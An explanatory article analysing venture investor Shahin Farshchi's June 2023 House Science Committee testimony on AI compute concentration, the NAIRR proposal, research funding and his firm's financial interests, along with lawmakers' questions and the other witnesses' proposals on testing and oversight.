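# Shahin Farshchi's June 2023 testimony to the House Science Committee on AI

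## The hearing of June 22, 2023, and its five witnesses

On June 22, 2023, Shahin Farshchi, a general partner at the venture capital firm Lux Capital, testified about artificial intelligence (AI) before the US House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology. He argued that a few cloud companies controlled the computing power that AI needs, and he asked Congress to pay for wider access to that power and to fund top researchers heavily. He was one of five witnesses at the hearing, titled "Artificial Intelligence: Advancing Innovation Towards the National Interest".

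The hearing ran from 10:02 a.m. to 12:08 p.m., according to the official transcript, the House Science Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Each witness submitted a written statement and had five minutes to speak. Farshchi's written and spoken versions differ in places. Many readers know the hearing from an unofficial transcript on the website Tech Policy Press, Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), which mistakenly dates the hearing to July 22, even though the page was published on June 25.

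### Why the committee met

OpenAI's release of the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 had led many committees in both chambers of Congress to take up AI. Frank Lucas, the Oklahoma Republican who chaired the Science Committee, opened the hearing by saying that applications like ChatGPT had "taken the world by storm". He said he expected the hearing to be one of the first of several.

The committee's members had developed the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which set up a coordinated federal program for AI. The program's four aims are to keep the United States ahead in AI research, lead the world in trustworthy AI, prepare workers for the technology, and coordinate the research of civilian agencies with that of the military and the intelligence services. Lucas and the committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren of California, also pointed to the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National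 Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023 as voluntary guidance on managing the risks of AI systems.

The committee had authority over only part of AI policy. The House Science Committee's *Jurisdiction and Rules* gives its field as non-military research and development, including NIST, NASA, the government's civilian energy laboratories and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much university research. The House Democrats' *Committee on Science, Space, and Technology* adds the White House science office to the list. The subcommittee that handles AI policy covers antitrust and regulation only as they relate to developing and commercializing technology. Farshchi brought a plan for research funding, which the committee could draft into a bill. He also complained about the market power of companies such as Google and Microsoft, over which the committee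 had no general authority.

### The staff's briefing and its vocabulary

Committee staff gave members a ten-page briefing, the House Science Committee's *Hearing Charter* (2023). The *Hearing Charter* defines AI as computer systems that can perform tasks that typically require human intelligence. Most current AI comes from machine learning, in which developers run an algorithm that finds patterns in a large body of data instead of writing out rules for the system to follow. This process is called training, and it produces a model. Developers train a large language model, such as the one ChatGPT runs on, on very large amounts of text so that it can predict and produce language. "Foundation model" is a broader term for a general-purpose model on which developers can build many different applications.

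The most important term for Farshchi's testimony was "compute," which means the chips and data centers that developers use to train and run AI models, and the processing power this equipment supplies. Staff gave estimates of the cost of training OpenAI's models, which rose from about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019 to about $4 million for GPT-3 in 2020 and more than $100 million for GPT-4 in 2023, a more than two-thousandfold increase in four years. Even OpenAI was struggling to find enough processors. Staff also found that demand for computing at federal agencies was three or four times the supply.

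In the briefing, staff cited the same OpenAI analysis for two inconsistent figures on the growth of the compute behind the largest AI work. They wrote in one place that it had grown 300,000-fold since 2012, and in another that it had grown by 300,000,000 percent. A 300,000-fold rise is about 30,000,000 percent, so the two figures differ by a factor of ten.

The witnesses also spoke a good deal about "open source". In software, the phrase means code that anyone may use and modify. Applied to AI in 2023, it usually meant what people now call an open-weight model, one whose parameters (the numbers set during training) anyone can download and run. The newer term is more exact because a company can release those parameters and still keep its training data private. Staff noted that OpenAI had released GPT-2 openly but kept GPT-3 and GPT-4 closed, and that companies doing this mostly cited the risk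 of large-scale misuse.

Staff set six questions for the hearing. Two were about how Congress could shape AI to benefit the public most, and where federal research should fill gaps that private companies leave in making AI trustworthy. The others concerned the opportunities and risks of open-source AI, investment in science and engineering education, the changing demand for skilled labor, and the consequences of falling behind China. None was about who controls compute, which staff had covered in the background pages under the heading "computational scarcity". There they wrote that talent and leading research were gathering in a handful of large companies that could afford the cost.

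### Lucas on China

Lucas built his opening statement around competition with China. He said the United States was still ahead in AI research but the gap was narrowing. His main evidence was a Stanford ranking of universities by the number of AI papers published. Nine of the top ten were Chinese, and the only American one, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), was tenth.

The ranking comes from the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023), an annual survey by Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), and Lucas reported it almost correctly. In 2021, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which is a national research organization and not strictly a university, came first with 5,099 publications, and MIT had 1,745. Lucas left out Stanford HAI's caution that many Chinese research institutions are large, centralized bodies with thousands of researchers, so it is not very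 surprising that they publish more papers than most institutions elsewhere.

Lucas added that Chinese papers drew nearly the same percentage of citations as American ones, and took this as a sign that the gap in quality was closing too. The figures behind this remark, 22 percent for China and 24 percent for the United States, cover only conference papers. In journals, China had 29 percent of the world's citations and the United States had 15 percent. Among preprints, which researchers post online before peer review, the United States led by 29 percent to 21 percent. In 2022, American institutions produced 16 of the machine learning systems that Stanford HAI classed as significant, and Chinese institutions produced three. Lucas had good evidence that China was producing a great deal of research, but much weaker evidence that it was close to building the leading models.

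Dewey Murdick, one of the witnesses, was well placed to judge these numbers because he ran the Georgetown University center that had supplied Stanford with its publication data. When another Republican, Brian Babin of Texas, returned to the ranking later that morning, Murdick replied that research papers are easy to count, that patents, investment and talent matter too, and that China had more than four times as many people as the United States.

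Lucas's worry has held up fairly well on publications. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) reports that China leads in both the volume of AI papers and citations, while the United States still produces more of the top models. The best American model led by only 2.7 percent in March 2026. Reporting on the same index, The Next Web (2026) gave China 20.6 percent of citations and the United States 12.6 percent, and counted 50 notable American models and 30 Chinese ones in the previous year.

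Lucas described China's policy of state-financed investment funds, chosen "national champions" and tax breaks for start-ups, and said that America could not and should not copy it. He said Congress should instead make strategic investments, build the workforce and "establish proper safeguards without overregulation". The only safeguards he specified were technical standards and research into tools such as automatic detection of AI-generated media.

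### Lofgren on computing power

Lofgren, who represents part of Silicon Valley, was more open to regulation. She said it "may be necessary" but should leave room for innovation and keep the country in the lead. She listed risks including misinformation, discrimination and cybersecurity. She also wanted AI companies to settle their copyright dispute with the people whose work they train on before Congress had to.

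Her last point was closest to Farshchi's. In her prepared text, *Ranking Member Lofgren Opening Statement for Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*, Lofgren (2023) named a lack of access to computing and training data as one of the major barriers to an AI-capable workforce and to long-term American leadership. She said only large companies and "the most well-resourced institutions" had enough of either. (The official transcript says "well-researched", which is probably an error.) The Stanford figures support her point. Universities released most of the significant machine learning systems until 2014, but in 2022 industry released 32 and academia three. Stanford HAI attributed the change to the data, computing power and money that such systems now require.

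Lofgren said federal agencies had "good ideas already underway" to deal with this, and she asked the witnesses what more the country needed. She hoped Congress could soon move beyond fact-finding.

### What NAIRR was in June 2023

One of those ideas was the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a proposed shared federal supply of computing power, data and tools for AI researchers. It also dates to the 2020 act. Congress told the NSF to set up a task force, in consultation with the White House science office, to study whether the resource was feasible and advisable and to draw up a plan.

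The task force began work in June 2021 with 12 members from universities, government and private organizations, including a vice president of Google Cloud. The White House's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Task Force Releases Final Report* (2023) announced the task force's final report on January 24, five months before the hearing. The task force addressed an "access divide". Much AI research depends on large amounts of data and computing power that researchers outside rich technology companies and universities often cannot get.

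The NAIRR Task Force's plan, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023), called for a federation of existing and new facilities. Researchers would apply for computing time through a single portal and receive it from one of several providers, which could include commercial cloud companies and public supercomputing centers. The portal would also offer datasets, training materials and technical help. The NSF would house the program, an interagency committee would steer it, and an independent organization would run it day to day.

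The price was $2.6 billion over six years. Of this, $2.25 billion would buy the computing and other resources, in rounds of $750 million every two years to keep the equipment up to date. Running the operating organization would cost another $55 million to $65 million a year.

The task force intended the resource mainly for academic researchers, teachers and students, along with nonprofit groups and government agencies. Start-ups could also use it, but only if they had won federal small-business research grants or similar awards. A venture-backed company without such an award would have fallen outside the main user groups.

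In June 2023 NAIRR was still a proposal. The task force had asked Congress to authorize and fund it, and Congress had done neither. The task force had also outlined a smaller pilot that agencies could start in the meantime.

### The five witnesses

Jason Matheny, who spoke first, was president of RAND, a nonprofit research organization. He had earlier led White House policy on technology and national security and directed the intelligence agencies' advanced research office. Clement Delangue was co-founder and chief executive of Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Lucas introduced him as "Dr.", and Delangue told him that he was the only panelist without a PhD. Rumman Chowdhury, a Responsible AI Fellow at Harvard, had run Twitter's machine learning accountability team and founded a company that audited algorithms. Murdick, executive director of Georgetown's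 Center for Security and Emerging Technology, had been chief analytics officer at the Department of Homeland Security.

Farshchi was the only investor among them. A venture capital firm invests its clients' money in young companies in return for part ownership, and these are called its portfolio companies. In both his written and spoken testimony, Farshchi said his firm, Lux, managed $5 billion. Farshchi (2023), in *Written Testimony Before the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology*, described the clients as some of the country's largest foundations and endowments. He wrote that he had led the firm's investments in chips and chip manufacturing, rockets, satellites, driverless cars, virtual reality, automation and tools for building AI applications. In his spoken testimony, he said more broadly that he had helped create and fund companies in most of these fields, as well as in robotics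 and AI. Answering a question about workforce training, he said he had come up through California's community colleges in the late 1990s.

Farshchi used part of his testimony to present companies that Lux had backed. He mentioned Hugging Face and MosaicML, which helped businesses train and run their own AI models, in both his written and spoken statements. In the written statement he also described the defense company Anduril, the driverless-car software firm Applied Intuition, and Fiddler AI, which sells tools for monitoring AI systems. In the spoken one he replaced those three with Runway, a maker of AI video tools. Lux's co-founder Josh Wolfe testified five weeks later at the House China Select Committee's *Commanding Heights* (2023) hearing.

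Two of the five witnesses, Farshchi and Delangue, had a financial tie to each other. Lucas disclosed it when he introduced Delangue, saying that Hugging Face had raised over $100 million "with Lux Capital leading their last financing round", and Farshchi named the company as one of Lux's in his own testimony. The tie affects how much weight to give their shared praise of open-source AI that morning, because Hugging Face's business depends on open-source AI and Lux stood to gain if the company did well. No member asked either of them about the investment during the questioning.

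## What Farshchi asked Congress to do

Farshchi's two main requests were that Congress keep the AI market competitive by widening access to compute, and that it give larger grants to the best researchers. He made both in writing and in person, but when he spoke he left out his written passages on China and corporate secrecy, and accused Google and Microsoft more sharply.

### The argument about competition

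Farshchi started from the cost of training. In his written statement, he said the largest language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere and others cost over $100 million to train, and that models for other purposes, such as video analysis, cost roughly the same. In his spoken statement, he gave the same figure for the most advanced generative models. He cited no source in either statement. The committee staff's estimate for GPT-4 agreed with his, but staff had covered only OpenAI's models, so the figure for Anthropic and Cohere comes only from his testimony.

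Elsewhere in the written statement, he credited a "rapid collapse in the cost of compute" with turning old mathematical ideas into useful AI. Each calculation had become much cheaper, but developers of the largest models were using so many more that their total bill still rose.

Few companies own enough processors to train a model of this size, so most developers rent them. Farshchi wrote that these developers depended on Microsoft, Google and Amazon. These companies also train their own AI models, so a start-up that raises money to compete with Google may spend much of it renting Google's processors. Farshchi wrote that billions of dollars were flowing in this way to companies that already held huge amounts of data, which strengthened their position and OpenAI's. Microsoft owned part of OpenAI, and OpenAI trained its models on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure.

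In his spoken testimony, Farshchi went further, saying that Google and Microsoft were investing in AI start-ups on condition that the start-ups spend the money "solely on their own compute resources", according to the House Science Committee's transcript. His only example was Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and he did not describe the terms of any contract.

This claim, if true, weakens his own solution. Government-funded computing power would help start-ups that rent from Google because nobody else has enough processors, but start-ups that have promised to spend their investment at Google could not move that spending elsewhere. They would need a rule against such contracts, which Farshchi did not propose.

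Farshchi compared the situation to Standard Oil in both his written and spoken testimony. Standard Oil controlled most American oil refining in the late 19th century, and the Supreme Court broke it up in 1911. In his written testimony, Farshchi said that the existing concentration was "reminiscent of Standard Oil during the industrial revolution". In person, he said only that the country "could see" such a concentration if it did not provide fair access to computing.

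The spoken version is easier to defend. Standard Oil was one company, while Microsoft, Google and Amazon competed with each other for cloud customers. The comparison fits better on infrastructure, because Standard Oil controlled pipelines that its rivals needed, much as the cloud companies control processors that their rivals need. Farshchi asked the government to increase the supply of processors. He did not ask for a breakup, which the Science Committee had no power to pursue.

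### What he wanted the government to supply

His clearest request, in both versions, was that Congress authorize and fund NAIRR, though he did not say how much it should spend. He hoped that NAIRR and similar efforts would enable competitors of the three cloud companies to offer computing power to "fledgling AI startups".

The NAIRR Task Force had proposed a resource for "AI researchers and students", open to start-ups only if they held certain federal awards. Farshchi did not mention this limit. In his spoken statement he suggested "perhaps even endowing compute resources directly to the startups", which would have required looser rules.

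The budget was also small compared with the costs he described. The task force's $2.25 billion for computing and other resources averaged $375 million a year. At more than $100 million per model, a whole year's money would have paid for fewer than four of the largest training runs. NAIRR could have helped many researchers do smaller experiments, but it could not have helped many new companies match OpenAI.

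The plan let commercial cloud companies take part, so some of the money might have gone to Microsoft, Google and Amazon rather than to new suppliers. Farshchi's second proposal was aimed at new suppliers more directly, calling for federal "incentives" to help companies that wanted to compete with those three. He did not say whether he meant tax credits, loans, purchasing contracts or something else, so lawmakers could not have estimated the cost or judged who would qualify. As a precedent, he cited the high-performance computers that NIST, the Department of Energy and the Department of Defense had helped to build.

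His third proposal was to open government data. In his written statement, he asked the country to make "data it has captured" available to researchers and companies building large models. This would address the advantage he thought Microsoft and Google had from the data they already held. He left the proposal out of his opening remarks but returned to it when a member asked about smaller companies. He did not specify which data he meant or how agencies should protect personal information in it. Data that anyone can download would also help the three large companies, so newcomers could enter the field more easily but might not catch up.

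### Larger grants for top researchers

Farshchi's second main request was for Congress to "rebalance" AI funding toward the Department of Defense's approach. He said that the department concentrated its money on top investigators, the scientists who lead research projects, while the NSF tended to spread its money among more investigators.

His main evidence was OpenAI. In his written statement, he argued that it had taken the lead in language models by concentrating its resources while its rivals experimented with many kinds of AI. A few paragraphs earlier, he had presented OpenAI's dominance as part of the problem, and he acknowledged that the example was "in tension with the need for democratizing the tools" of AI research. He argued that Congress should both increase access and pay for research at the frontier. In his spoken statement, he did not call this a tension and said that both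 approaches have value "when balanced appropriately".

A government could pursue both aims by giving many researchers basic access to processors through NAIRR and awarding a few very large grants. With a fixed budget, however, spending more on large grants would leave less for wider access, and Farshchi did not say how to decide the split.

### Who funded Schulman and Ho

In his written statement, Farshchi used two examples from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for ambitious, high-risk research, to show that concentrated funding worked. He wrote that DARPA's approach had led to the career of John Schulman, who invented two important training methods, co-founded OpenAI and designed ChatGPT. He also wrote that DARPA had funded Jonathan Ho, whose work underlies AI image generators. Both men published the relevant research while at the University of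 California, Berkeley, and both papers list their funders.

*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) is about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. It introduces TRPO, a method for updating the program's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. TRPO estimates how much a change to the policy would raise the reward, then picks the best change within a fixed limit on how far the new policy may differ from the old one on average. Schulman and his colleagues proved that a stricter, theoretical version never makes the policy worse. In tests, programs trained with TRPO learned to make simulated robots swim, hop and walk, and to play seven Atari games. Schulman later developed PPO, a simpler method based on the same principle, which OpenAI used in training ChatGPT.

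Farshchi was right about DARPA here. Schulman and colleagues thanked it for a Young Faculty Award and did not name the NSF. But they also thanked two other military funders, the Office of Naval Research and the Army Research Office, and DARPA's award went to an early-career professor, more for promise than for being already at the top of the field. The paper gives no amounts and concerns only one of OpenAI's founders, so it cannot confirm Farshchi's spoken claim that the founders had received "relatively large" defense grants.

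The second example fits less well. In *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020) trained a neural network to remove noise from images. They added a little random noise to a picture at each of 1,000 steps, until nothing recognizable remained, and trained the network to predict the noise. To create a new picture, they started from pure noise and ran the process backwards. Other researchers had introduced diffusion models in 2015 but had not shown that the models could produce high-quality images.

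Farshchi called this the key paper for text-to-image models and said it led diffusion models to displace the older generative adversarial networks. That is a reasonable description of its later influence, but the paper itself did not use text prompts, and its results were close to those of adversarial networks. On a standard set of small images, the new model narrowly beat the best comparable adversarial network, with an error score of 3.17 against 3.26. On larger pictures of churches and bedrooms, it produced images similar in quality to those of an earlier adversarial network.

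Ho and colleagues did not name DARPA among the funders of the paper Farshchi singled out, though DARPA may have supported Ho's other work. Their military funding came from the Office of Naval Research, through an early-career award. They also thanked the NSF, which Farshchi had contrasted with DARPA, for a graduate fellowship from a program that supports many individual students. Google provided the processors free of charge. This supports Farshchi's point that even leading university researchers depended on a large company for compute, although it also shows that Google gave outsiders access.

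The two examples are also less independent than they look. Berkeley professor Pieter Abbeel co-authored both papers, so Farshchi had in effect picked two students from one laboratory. Steady military support for that group was followed by two major advances, which could be taken as evidence for concentrated funding. But Farshchi chose both cases because they had succeeded. To show that large grants work better, he would also have needed to count the well-funded researchers who produced little, and to compare well-funded researchers with those who received smaller NSF grants.

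### The argument about China

In his written statement, Farshchi also argued for the spending on national security grounds. He wrote that America's adversaries were using AI to spy on and control their people. He argued that the United States had to invest in compute and open its data to more researchers and companies to stay ahead of "countries like China". He cited the task force's finding that researchers in China published more AI papers and filed more patent applications than those in the United States.

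In his spoken statement, Farshchi referred to America's "dominant position" and "national dominance at the global stage" but did not name China. His proposals were the same, so the omission changed the tone more than the substance.

These counts have the same weakness as Lucas's publication ranking. Farshchi also left out a step in his argument. He assumed that a market with more competitors would keep the country ahead, because start-ups develop new ideas and push large companies to improve. This is plausible, but a critic might say that the concentration he objected to was a source of the American lead. American companies were building most of the leading models in 2023, partly because a few of them were rich enough to pay for the training. Farshchi did not respond to this objection.

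### Questioning companies that keep secrets

In his written statement, but not in his opening remarks, Farshchi asked Congress to question companies that use competition or safety to justify a lack of transparency. He was concerned that leading AI companies would be "tempted to limit transparency to retain a competitive edge". He quoted the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, which states that trustworthy AI depends on accountability, and that accountability depends on transparency. He did not name a company, but OpenAI, which kept GPT-3 and GPT-4 closed, was an obvious example.

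During the questioning, Matheny, the president of RAND, made a serious safety case for withholding some information. He said that people were only beginning to learn how the largest models could help someone develop cyberweapons or biological weapons, or spread disinformation on a massive scale. He wanted the government to require testing before such models were published, because developers could not take them back afterwards. A company can correct a mistake in a closed model or cut off a dangerous user, but it cannot do either with an open-weight model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

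Farshchi asked Congress to question the safety argument rather than reject it, and his request is partly compatible with that argument. A company that says a model is too dangerous to release could still publish its test results, describe its training data or let outside experts examine the model in private. This would let Congress judge whether the company was protecting the public or its market share. But Farshchi did not say what kind of transparency he meant, and the risk depends heavily on that, since a summary of test results is much less useful to an attacker than the model itself.

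### The companies he praised

Farshchi used Lux's portfolio companies as examples. He named Anduril, Hugging Face, MosaicML, Applied Intuition and Fiddler AI in his written testimony, and Hugging Face, MosaicML and Runway in person. He praised Anduril for combining data from many sensors into a single picture for the military, and called Hugging Face the most popular open platform for people who build AI. In both versions he credited these companies' progress largely to the committee's work, including its efforts at "democratizing access to computing resources". This credit was generous, since Congress had not yet funded NAIRR.

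He made his most specific claims about MosaicML, which gave customers full copies of its models. He said in both versions that its language models had outperformed OpenAI's GPT-3. MosaicML made the same claim on the day of the hearing, when it released MPT-30B. SiliconANGLE's *MosaicML releases open-source 30B parameter AI model for enterprise applications* (2023) is time-stamped 10:00 a.m., two minutes before Lucas opened the hearing. MPT-30B had 30 billion parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion, so companies could run MosaicML's model more easily on their own machines.

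MosaicML's announcement, published as AIwire's *MosaicML Releases Open-Source MPT-30B LLMs* (2023), claimed that the model surpassed "the original GPT-3", but Farshchi did not specify that version. OpenAI had released the original GPT-3 in 2020 and had since moved on to GPT-4, so a listener could easily have taken Farshchi to mean that MosaicML's model was close to OpenAI's best. The Decoder's *MPT-30B* attributed the claim to the company and noted that outsiders could not easily check it at the time. The research group Epoch AI later compared models by their benchmark results, and its *MPT-30B* ranks the model seventh of the 13 that the group tracked at its release.

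The staff estimated that GPT-3 had cost only about $4 million to train, far below the $100 million figure. MosaicML's success therefore showed that a start-up could catch up with an older model, which is consistent with Farshchi's view that the newest models were out of reach for most companies.

Farshchi also called MosaicML's smaller model, MPT-7B, the most downloaded large language model in history. MosaicML's own account, *MPT-30B*, now published online by Databricks, reports more than three million downloads for four versions of MPT-7B combined. That is a lot for a model released in May 2023, but the company gave no figures for other models, so it does not establish a record.

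### Lux's financial interest

Farshchi was open about Lux's investments, and most of his proposals would have helped them. Cheaper compute would have cut one of an AI start-up's largest costs, so investors could have put in less money or kept a larger share of the company. Open government data would have given start-ups free training material. MosaicML, which sold other businesses the infrastructure to train and run models, might have qualified for help as a rival to the cloud companies. Pressure on OpenAI to be more transparent would have favored Hugging Face and MosaicML, which offered openness as an advantage, and Fiddler AI, which sold auditing tools. Larger research grants would have helped Lux less directly, since the firm looks for founders turning scientific breakthroughs into companies.

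Eight days after the hearing, the programmer Willison (2023) noted in *Databricks Signs Definitive Agreement to Acquire MosaicML, a Leading Generative AI Platform* that the data company Databricks was buying MosaicML for $1.3 billion. Farshchi had not mentioned a possible sale or said how much of MosaicML Lux owned.

None of this disproves his argument that three companies control most of the compute for large models. Lofgren and the committee's staff, who had no stake in Lux's companies, had raised much the same concern. His proposals would also have helped start-ups that competed with Lux's own and university researchers in whom Lux had no investment.

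Farshchi's interest as an investor in AI start-ups matters most where listeners had only his word. Anyone could look up the cost estimates and the task force's plan. But to check his claim that Google and Microsoft required start-ups to spend the money they invested on the two companies' own compute, Congress would have needed to see the contracts, which are usually private. He was in a good position to know about these terms, but he also had a reason to describe them unfavorably.

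## How lawmakers, fellow witnesses and the press responded

Sixteen committee members asked questions after the opening statements, and Farshchi responded to six of those members. According to the House Science Committee's transcript, Lucas, Eric Sorensen of Illinois, Valerie Foushee of North Carolina and Ted Lieu of California questioned him directly. He volunteered answers to Lofgren and to Max Miller of Ohio. Members turned most often to Chowdhury, who took direct questions from nine of them.

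### Whether the government could catch up

Lofgren's question came closest to Farshchi's main argument. She said that large language models needed so much computing power that only "basically three very large private-sector entities" had enough. She said OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told members at a breakfast the month before that catching up might not be possible. She asked whether it was still viable for the government to build computing power for companies and academics.

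Farshchi thought a computing facility designed only to train large language models could quickly catch up with the three companies. He said they had built their facilities for internal use and only later repurposed them for AI, and that chip designers must trade breadth of function against performance at a single task. He compared such a facility to the specialized resources the country had built for World War II and the Persian Gulf War.

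He was right about the trade-off, but the large companies could specialize too, and Google had been designing its own AI chips for years. Manufacturing was another obstacle. Later that morning, Matheny told Rich McCormick, a Georgia Republican, that the country depended on Taiwan for 90 percent of its most advanced chips. A federal program would probably have had to compete with Google and Microsoft for chips from the same factories. Farshchi gave no cost estimate or timetable, and an effort on a wartime scale would have cost far more than the NAIRR task force had proposed to spend.

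### Data for smaller companies

Foushee asked Farshchi and Delangue what smaller companies needed in order to get computing and data. Farshchi spoke only about data. He called the situation "the wild west" because companies did not know whether training on certain datasets was illegal or unethical. He said the government could remove that doubt by releasing data and telling companies to use it.

He connected this doubt to Lofgren's earlier discussion with Chowdhury about licensing, which requires government permission before acting, and registration, which only requires telling the government. But that discussion was about oversight of AI systems and the people who test them, while the legal doubt about training data comes mainly from copyright. Darrell Issa, a California Republican whose subcommittee handled copyright, had asked that morning whether AI companies could absorb every published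 book without paying and call it "fair use", the legal doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying. Farshchi did not join the discussion of this question, in which Chowdhury said that copyright holders should be paid and Delangue said he would allow the use of such works for open science but treat private commercial use differently.

Official datasets would have given start-ups a safer source of training material. They could not have replaced the books, journalism and web pages that large language models learn from, or settled whether companies owed money for works they had already used.

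Delangue and Murdick gave compute less weight than Farshchi did, though neither disputed the need for it. Delangue told Foushee that "it's not just compute" and that companies also needed good data and access to AI systems. Murdick recommended a balanced portfolio of investment in compute, data and talent. In *Written Testimony of Dr. Dewey Murdick* (2023), he called the importance of people his center's most consistent finding since 2019.

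### Whether OpenAI could make money

Lieu cited estimates that OpenAI had lost more than $500 million the previous year, and asked Farshchi whether the company could be profitable. Farshchi said he was not close to OpenAI and did not know its commercial plans, then began talking about AI's benefits to the economy. When Lieu told him that was not the question, Farshchi replied, "I don't have an answer for you, unfortunately."

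Whether large models could be profitable mattered to Farshchi's case because he had described OpenAI as dominant. A company can lose money and still keep rivals out if a rich partner such as Microsoft pays its bills. But if no company could earn back the cost of a large model, public money that helped start-ups train one would have drawn them into an unprofitable business.

Lieu then asked whether any large language model could be profitable. Delangue replied that companies were mostly using smaller, specialized models, which cost less to run. He said a bank's chatbot does not need to tell customers about the meaning of life. If he was right, the $100 million cost of training kept start-ups out of less of the market than Farshchi had suggested.

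### Defense and community colleges

Lucas asked Farshchi how civilian AI research had changed defense technology and how he expected the relationship to develop. Farshchi said he expected it to grow stronger. He said open-source tools saved companies from reinventing existing technology, and venture investors were "very excited" about products with both civilian and military uses. He said investors in the data-analysis company Palantir had "profited greatly" from its focus on government customers, and said the same of the rocket company SpaceX.

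Farshchi's answer was about investment. He did not explain how civilian AI research had changed defense, though Anduril, the first company in his written statement, would have been a good example. He also did not address the problem that foreign militaries can use open source too. Lieu put a similar problem to Delangue, asking how America could lead "if it's all open source where our peer competitors simply copy it". Delangue said that open research had put the country ahead and that growing secrecy was eroding its lead. Lieu countered that founders came to the United States partly because its laws stopped people from copying their work.

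Miller's question about community colleges seemed to be meant for Murdick, who had recommended expanding their role in AI training, but Farshchi answered first. In his experience, the colleges prepared students either to transfer to a university or to enter an existing trade. He wanted them to also retrain workers for jobs that AI would create in the next couple of years. Murdick agreed and suggested short certificate courses. In his written statement, he had proposed federal grants or tax credits for partnerships between colleges and industry.

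### Driverless buses

Sorensen had recently met union leaders from two Illinois bus systems who were worried about driverless buses. He asked Farshchi how to ensure safety if such vehicles carried schoolchildren, and how to protect them from hackers.

Farshchi's reply was his fullest account of how the government should regulate AI. He used aviation as his model because aircraft had to meet certain guidelines before they could fly, and flying had become very safe. Driverless vehicles, he said, were still at the stage aviation was at in the early 20th century. Their makers were changing them rapidly, and nobody knew exactly how they might fail. He said that once the technology had matured and its weak points were clear, the government could require tests, as it already did for crashworthiness. The vehicles should have to be safer than human drivers, and only when they had passed "should we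 consider them for use". He did not answer the question about hackers.

Farshchi's position was cautious for an investor in driverless cars. Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat, had complained earlier that Cruise, General Motors' driverless-car subsidiary, was allowed to make only 2,500 cars, and she wanted Congress to raise the limit. Farshchi asked for nothing similar. However, Lux had a stake in Applied Intuition, which sold software for testing driverless vehicles, so compulsory tests might have brought that company more customers.

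### How many miles would be enough

As an example of such a test, Farshchi said that if human error causes an accident every 100,000 miles, driverless vehicles should have to be "safe for at least 100,000 miles". The figure was an illustration, and he did not describe the test in detail. A test that required a vehicle to drive that distance only once without a crash would be too easy to pass.

Suppose crashes happen at random, at a steady average rate. If a vehicle averages one crash every 100,000 miles, its chance of driving *d* miles without a crash is e^(−*d*/100,000), where e is about 2.718. A vehicle no safer than a human driver would therefore have about a 37 percent chance of driving 100,000 miles without a crash and passing.

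A stricter test would give such a vehicle only a 5 percent chance of passing. Solving e^(−*d*/100,000) = 0.05 gives a distance of about 300,000 miles. Completing that distance without a crash would show, with 95 percent confidence, that a vehicle was no worse than a human driver. A hundred identical vehicles could cover the distance by driving 3,000 miles each.

| Vehicle's true crash rate | Chance of 100,000 crash-free miles | Chance of 300,000 crash-free miles |
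|---|---|---|
| One per 50,000 miles | 14% | 0.2% |
| One per 100,000 miles (same as the human driver) | 37% | 5% |
| One per 200,000 miles | 61% | 22% |
| One per 1,000,000 miles | 90% | 74% |

The stricter test would also fail many good vehicles. A vehicle twice as safe as a human driver would fail it 78 percent of the time. Regulators could reduce this problem with a longer test that allows some crashes. For example, allowing at most one crash in about 474,000 miles would give the same confidence, and the same vehicle would pass 31 percent of the time instead of 22 percent.

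Deaths are much harder to test for. The US has roughly one road death per 100 million miles driven, so the same method would require about 300 million miles without a death. A software update can also change how a vehicle drives, making its earlier record a poor guide. This supports Farshchi's view that regulators would struggle to certify vehicles that their makers were still changing rapidly.

He also said that the vehicles were "perhaps 98% safe" and needed to be 99.999 percent safe, but he did not say what the percentages measured. If he meant the share of miles driven without a crash, 99.999 percent matches his example exactly. But 98 percent would then mean a crash every 50 miles, which is very unlikely to be what he meant.

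### When to test AI models

Matheny also cited aviation, but to argue that the government should set safety standards for AI now. He said such standards had helped the early aviation industry by winning customers' trust. In *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he called for developers to assess the risks before training a model and, before deploying it, to run safety evaluations and "red team" tests, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail or misbehave.

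He also wanted companies to report large computing clusters, training runs and models, with example thresholds of 1,000 AI chips, 10^26 operations and 100 billion parameters. If each chip performed 10^15 operations a second, 1,000 chips running without pause would need more than three years to reach 10^26 operations. A company would therefore have had to report its cluster long before it could finish a training run of that size.

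These reports were closer to registration than to licensing, and mainly the large companies that Farshchi was worried about would have had to file them. OpenAI's GPT-3 was above Matheny's example threshold for models, while MosaicML's new model was well below it.

Matheny also suggested that the government use its contracts with cloud companies to require safety testing by everyone who trained models on their machines. This idea fits less easily with Farshchi's plan, because it is simplest to carry out when a few companies own most of the machines. If his plan had created more suppliers, the government would have had more contracts to write and enforce, although it could have attached the same conditions to any compute it paid for.

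Lucas asked Matheny whether it was better to regulate particular uses of AI or restrict its development more broadly. Matheny replied that people might not know enough in advance to specify the uses of the largest general-purpose models. Delangue preferred rules for specific high-risk uses, and Farshchi's test for driverless vehicles was a rule of that kind. The test works for cars because regulators can count crashes and compare the total with the human record, but they cannot wait for a similar record of biological attacks. Farshchi never said whether developers of language models should also have time to mature before government testing, so he may not have disagreed with Matheny.

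Farshchi did not discuss catastrophic risks from AI in either statement or in his answers. Lofgren had mentioned that some people saw a threat to humanity's existence, and Matheny had warned of cyberweapons and biological weapons. Chowdhury told McCormick that people were "very, very far" from scenarios like the *Terminator* films. She wanted attention on present harms, such as an algorithm that wrongly kept people of color off kidney transplant lists. Farshchi's closest remark, in writing, was that Fiddler AI helped businesses avoid hurting themselves through problems such as bias and "algorithms going rogue". No member asked him about catastrophic risks, and his views on them cannot be inferred from his silence.

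### Openness and oversight

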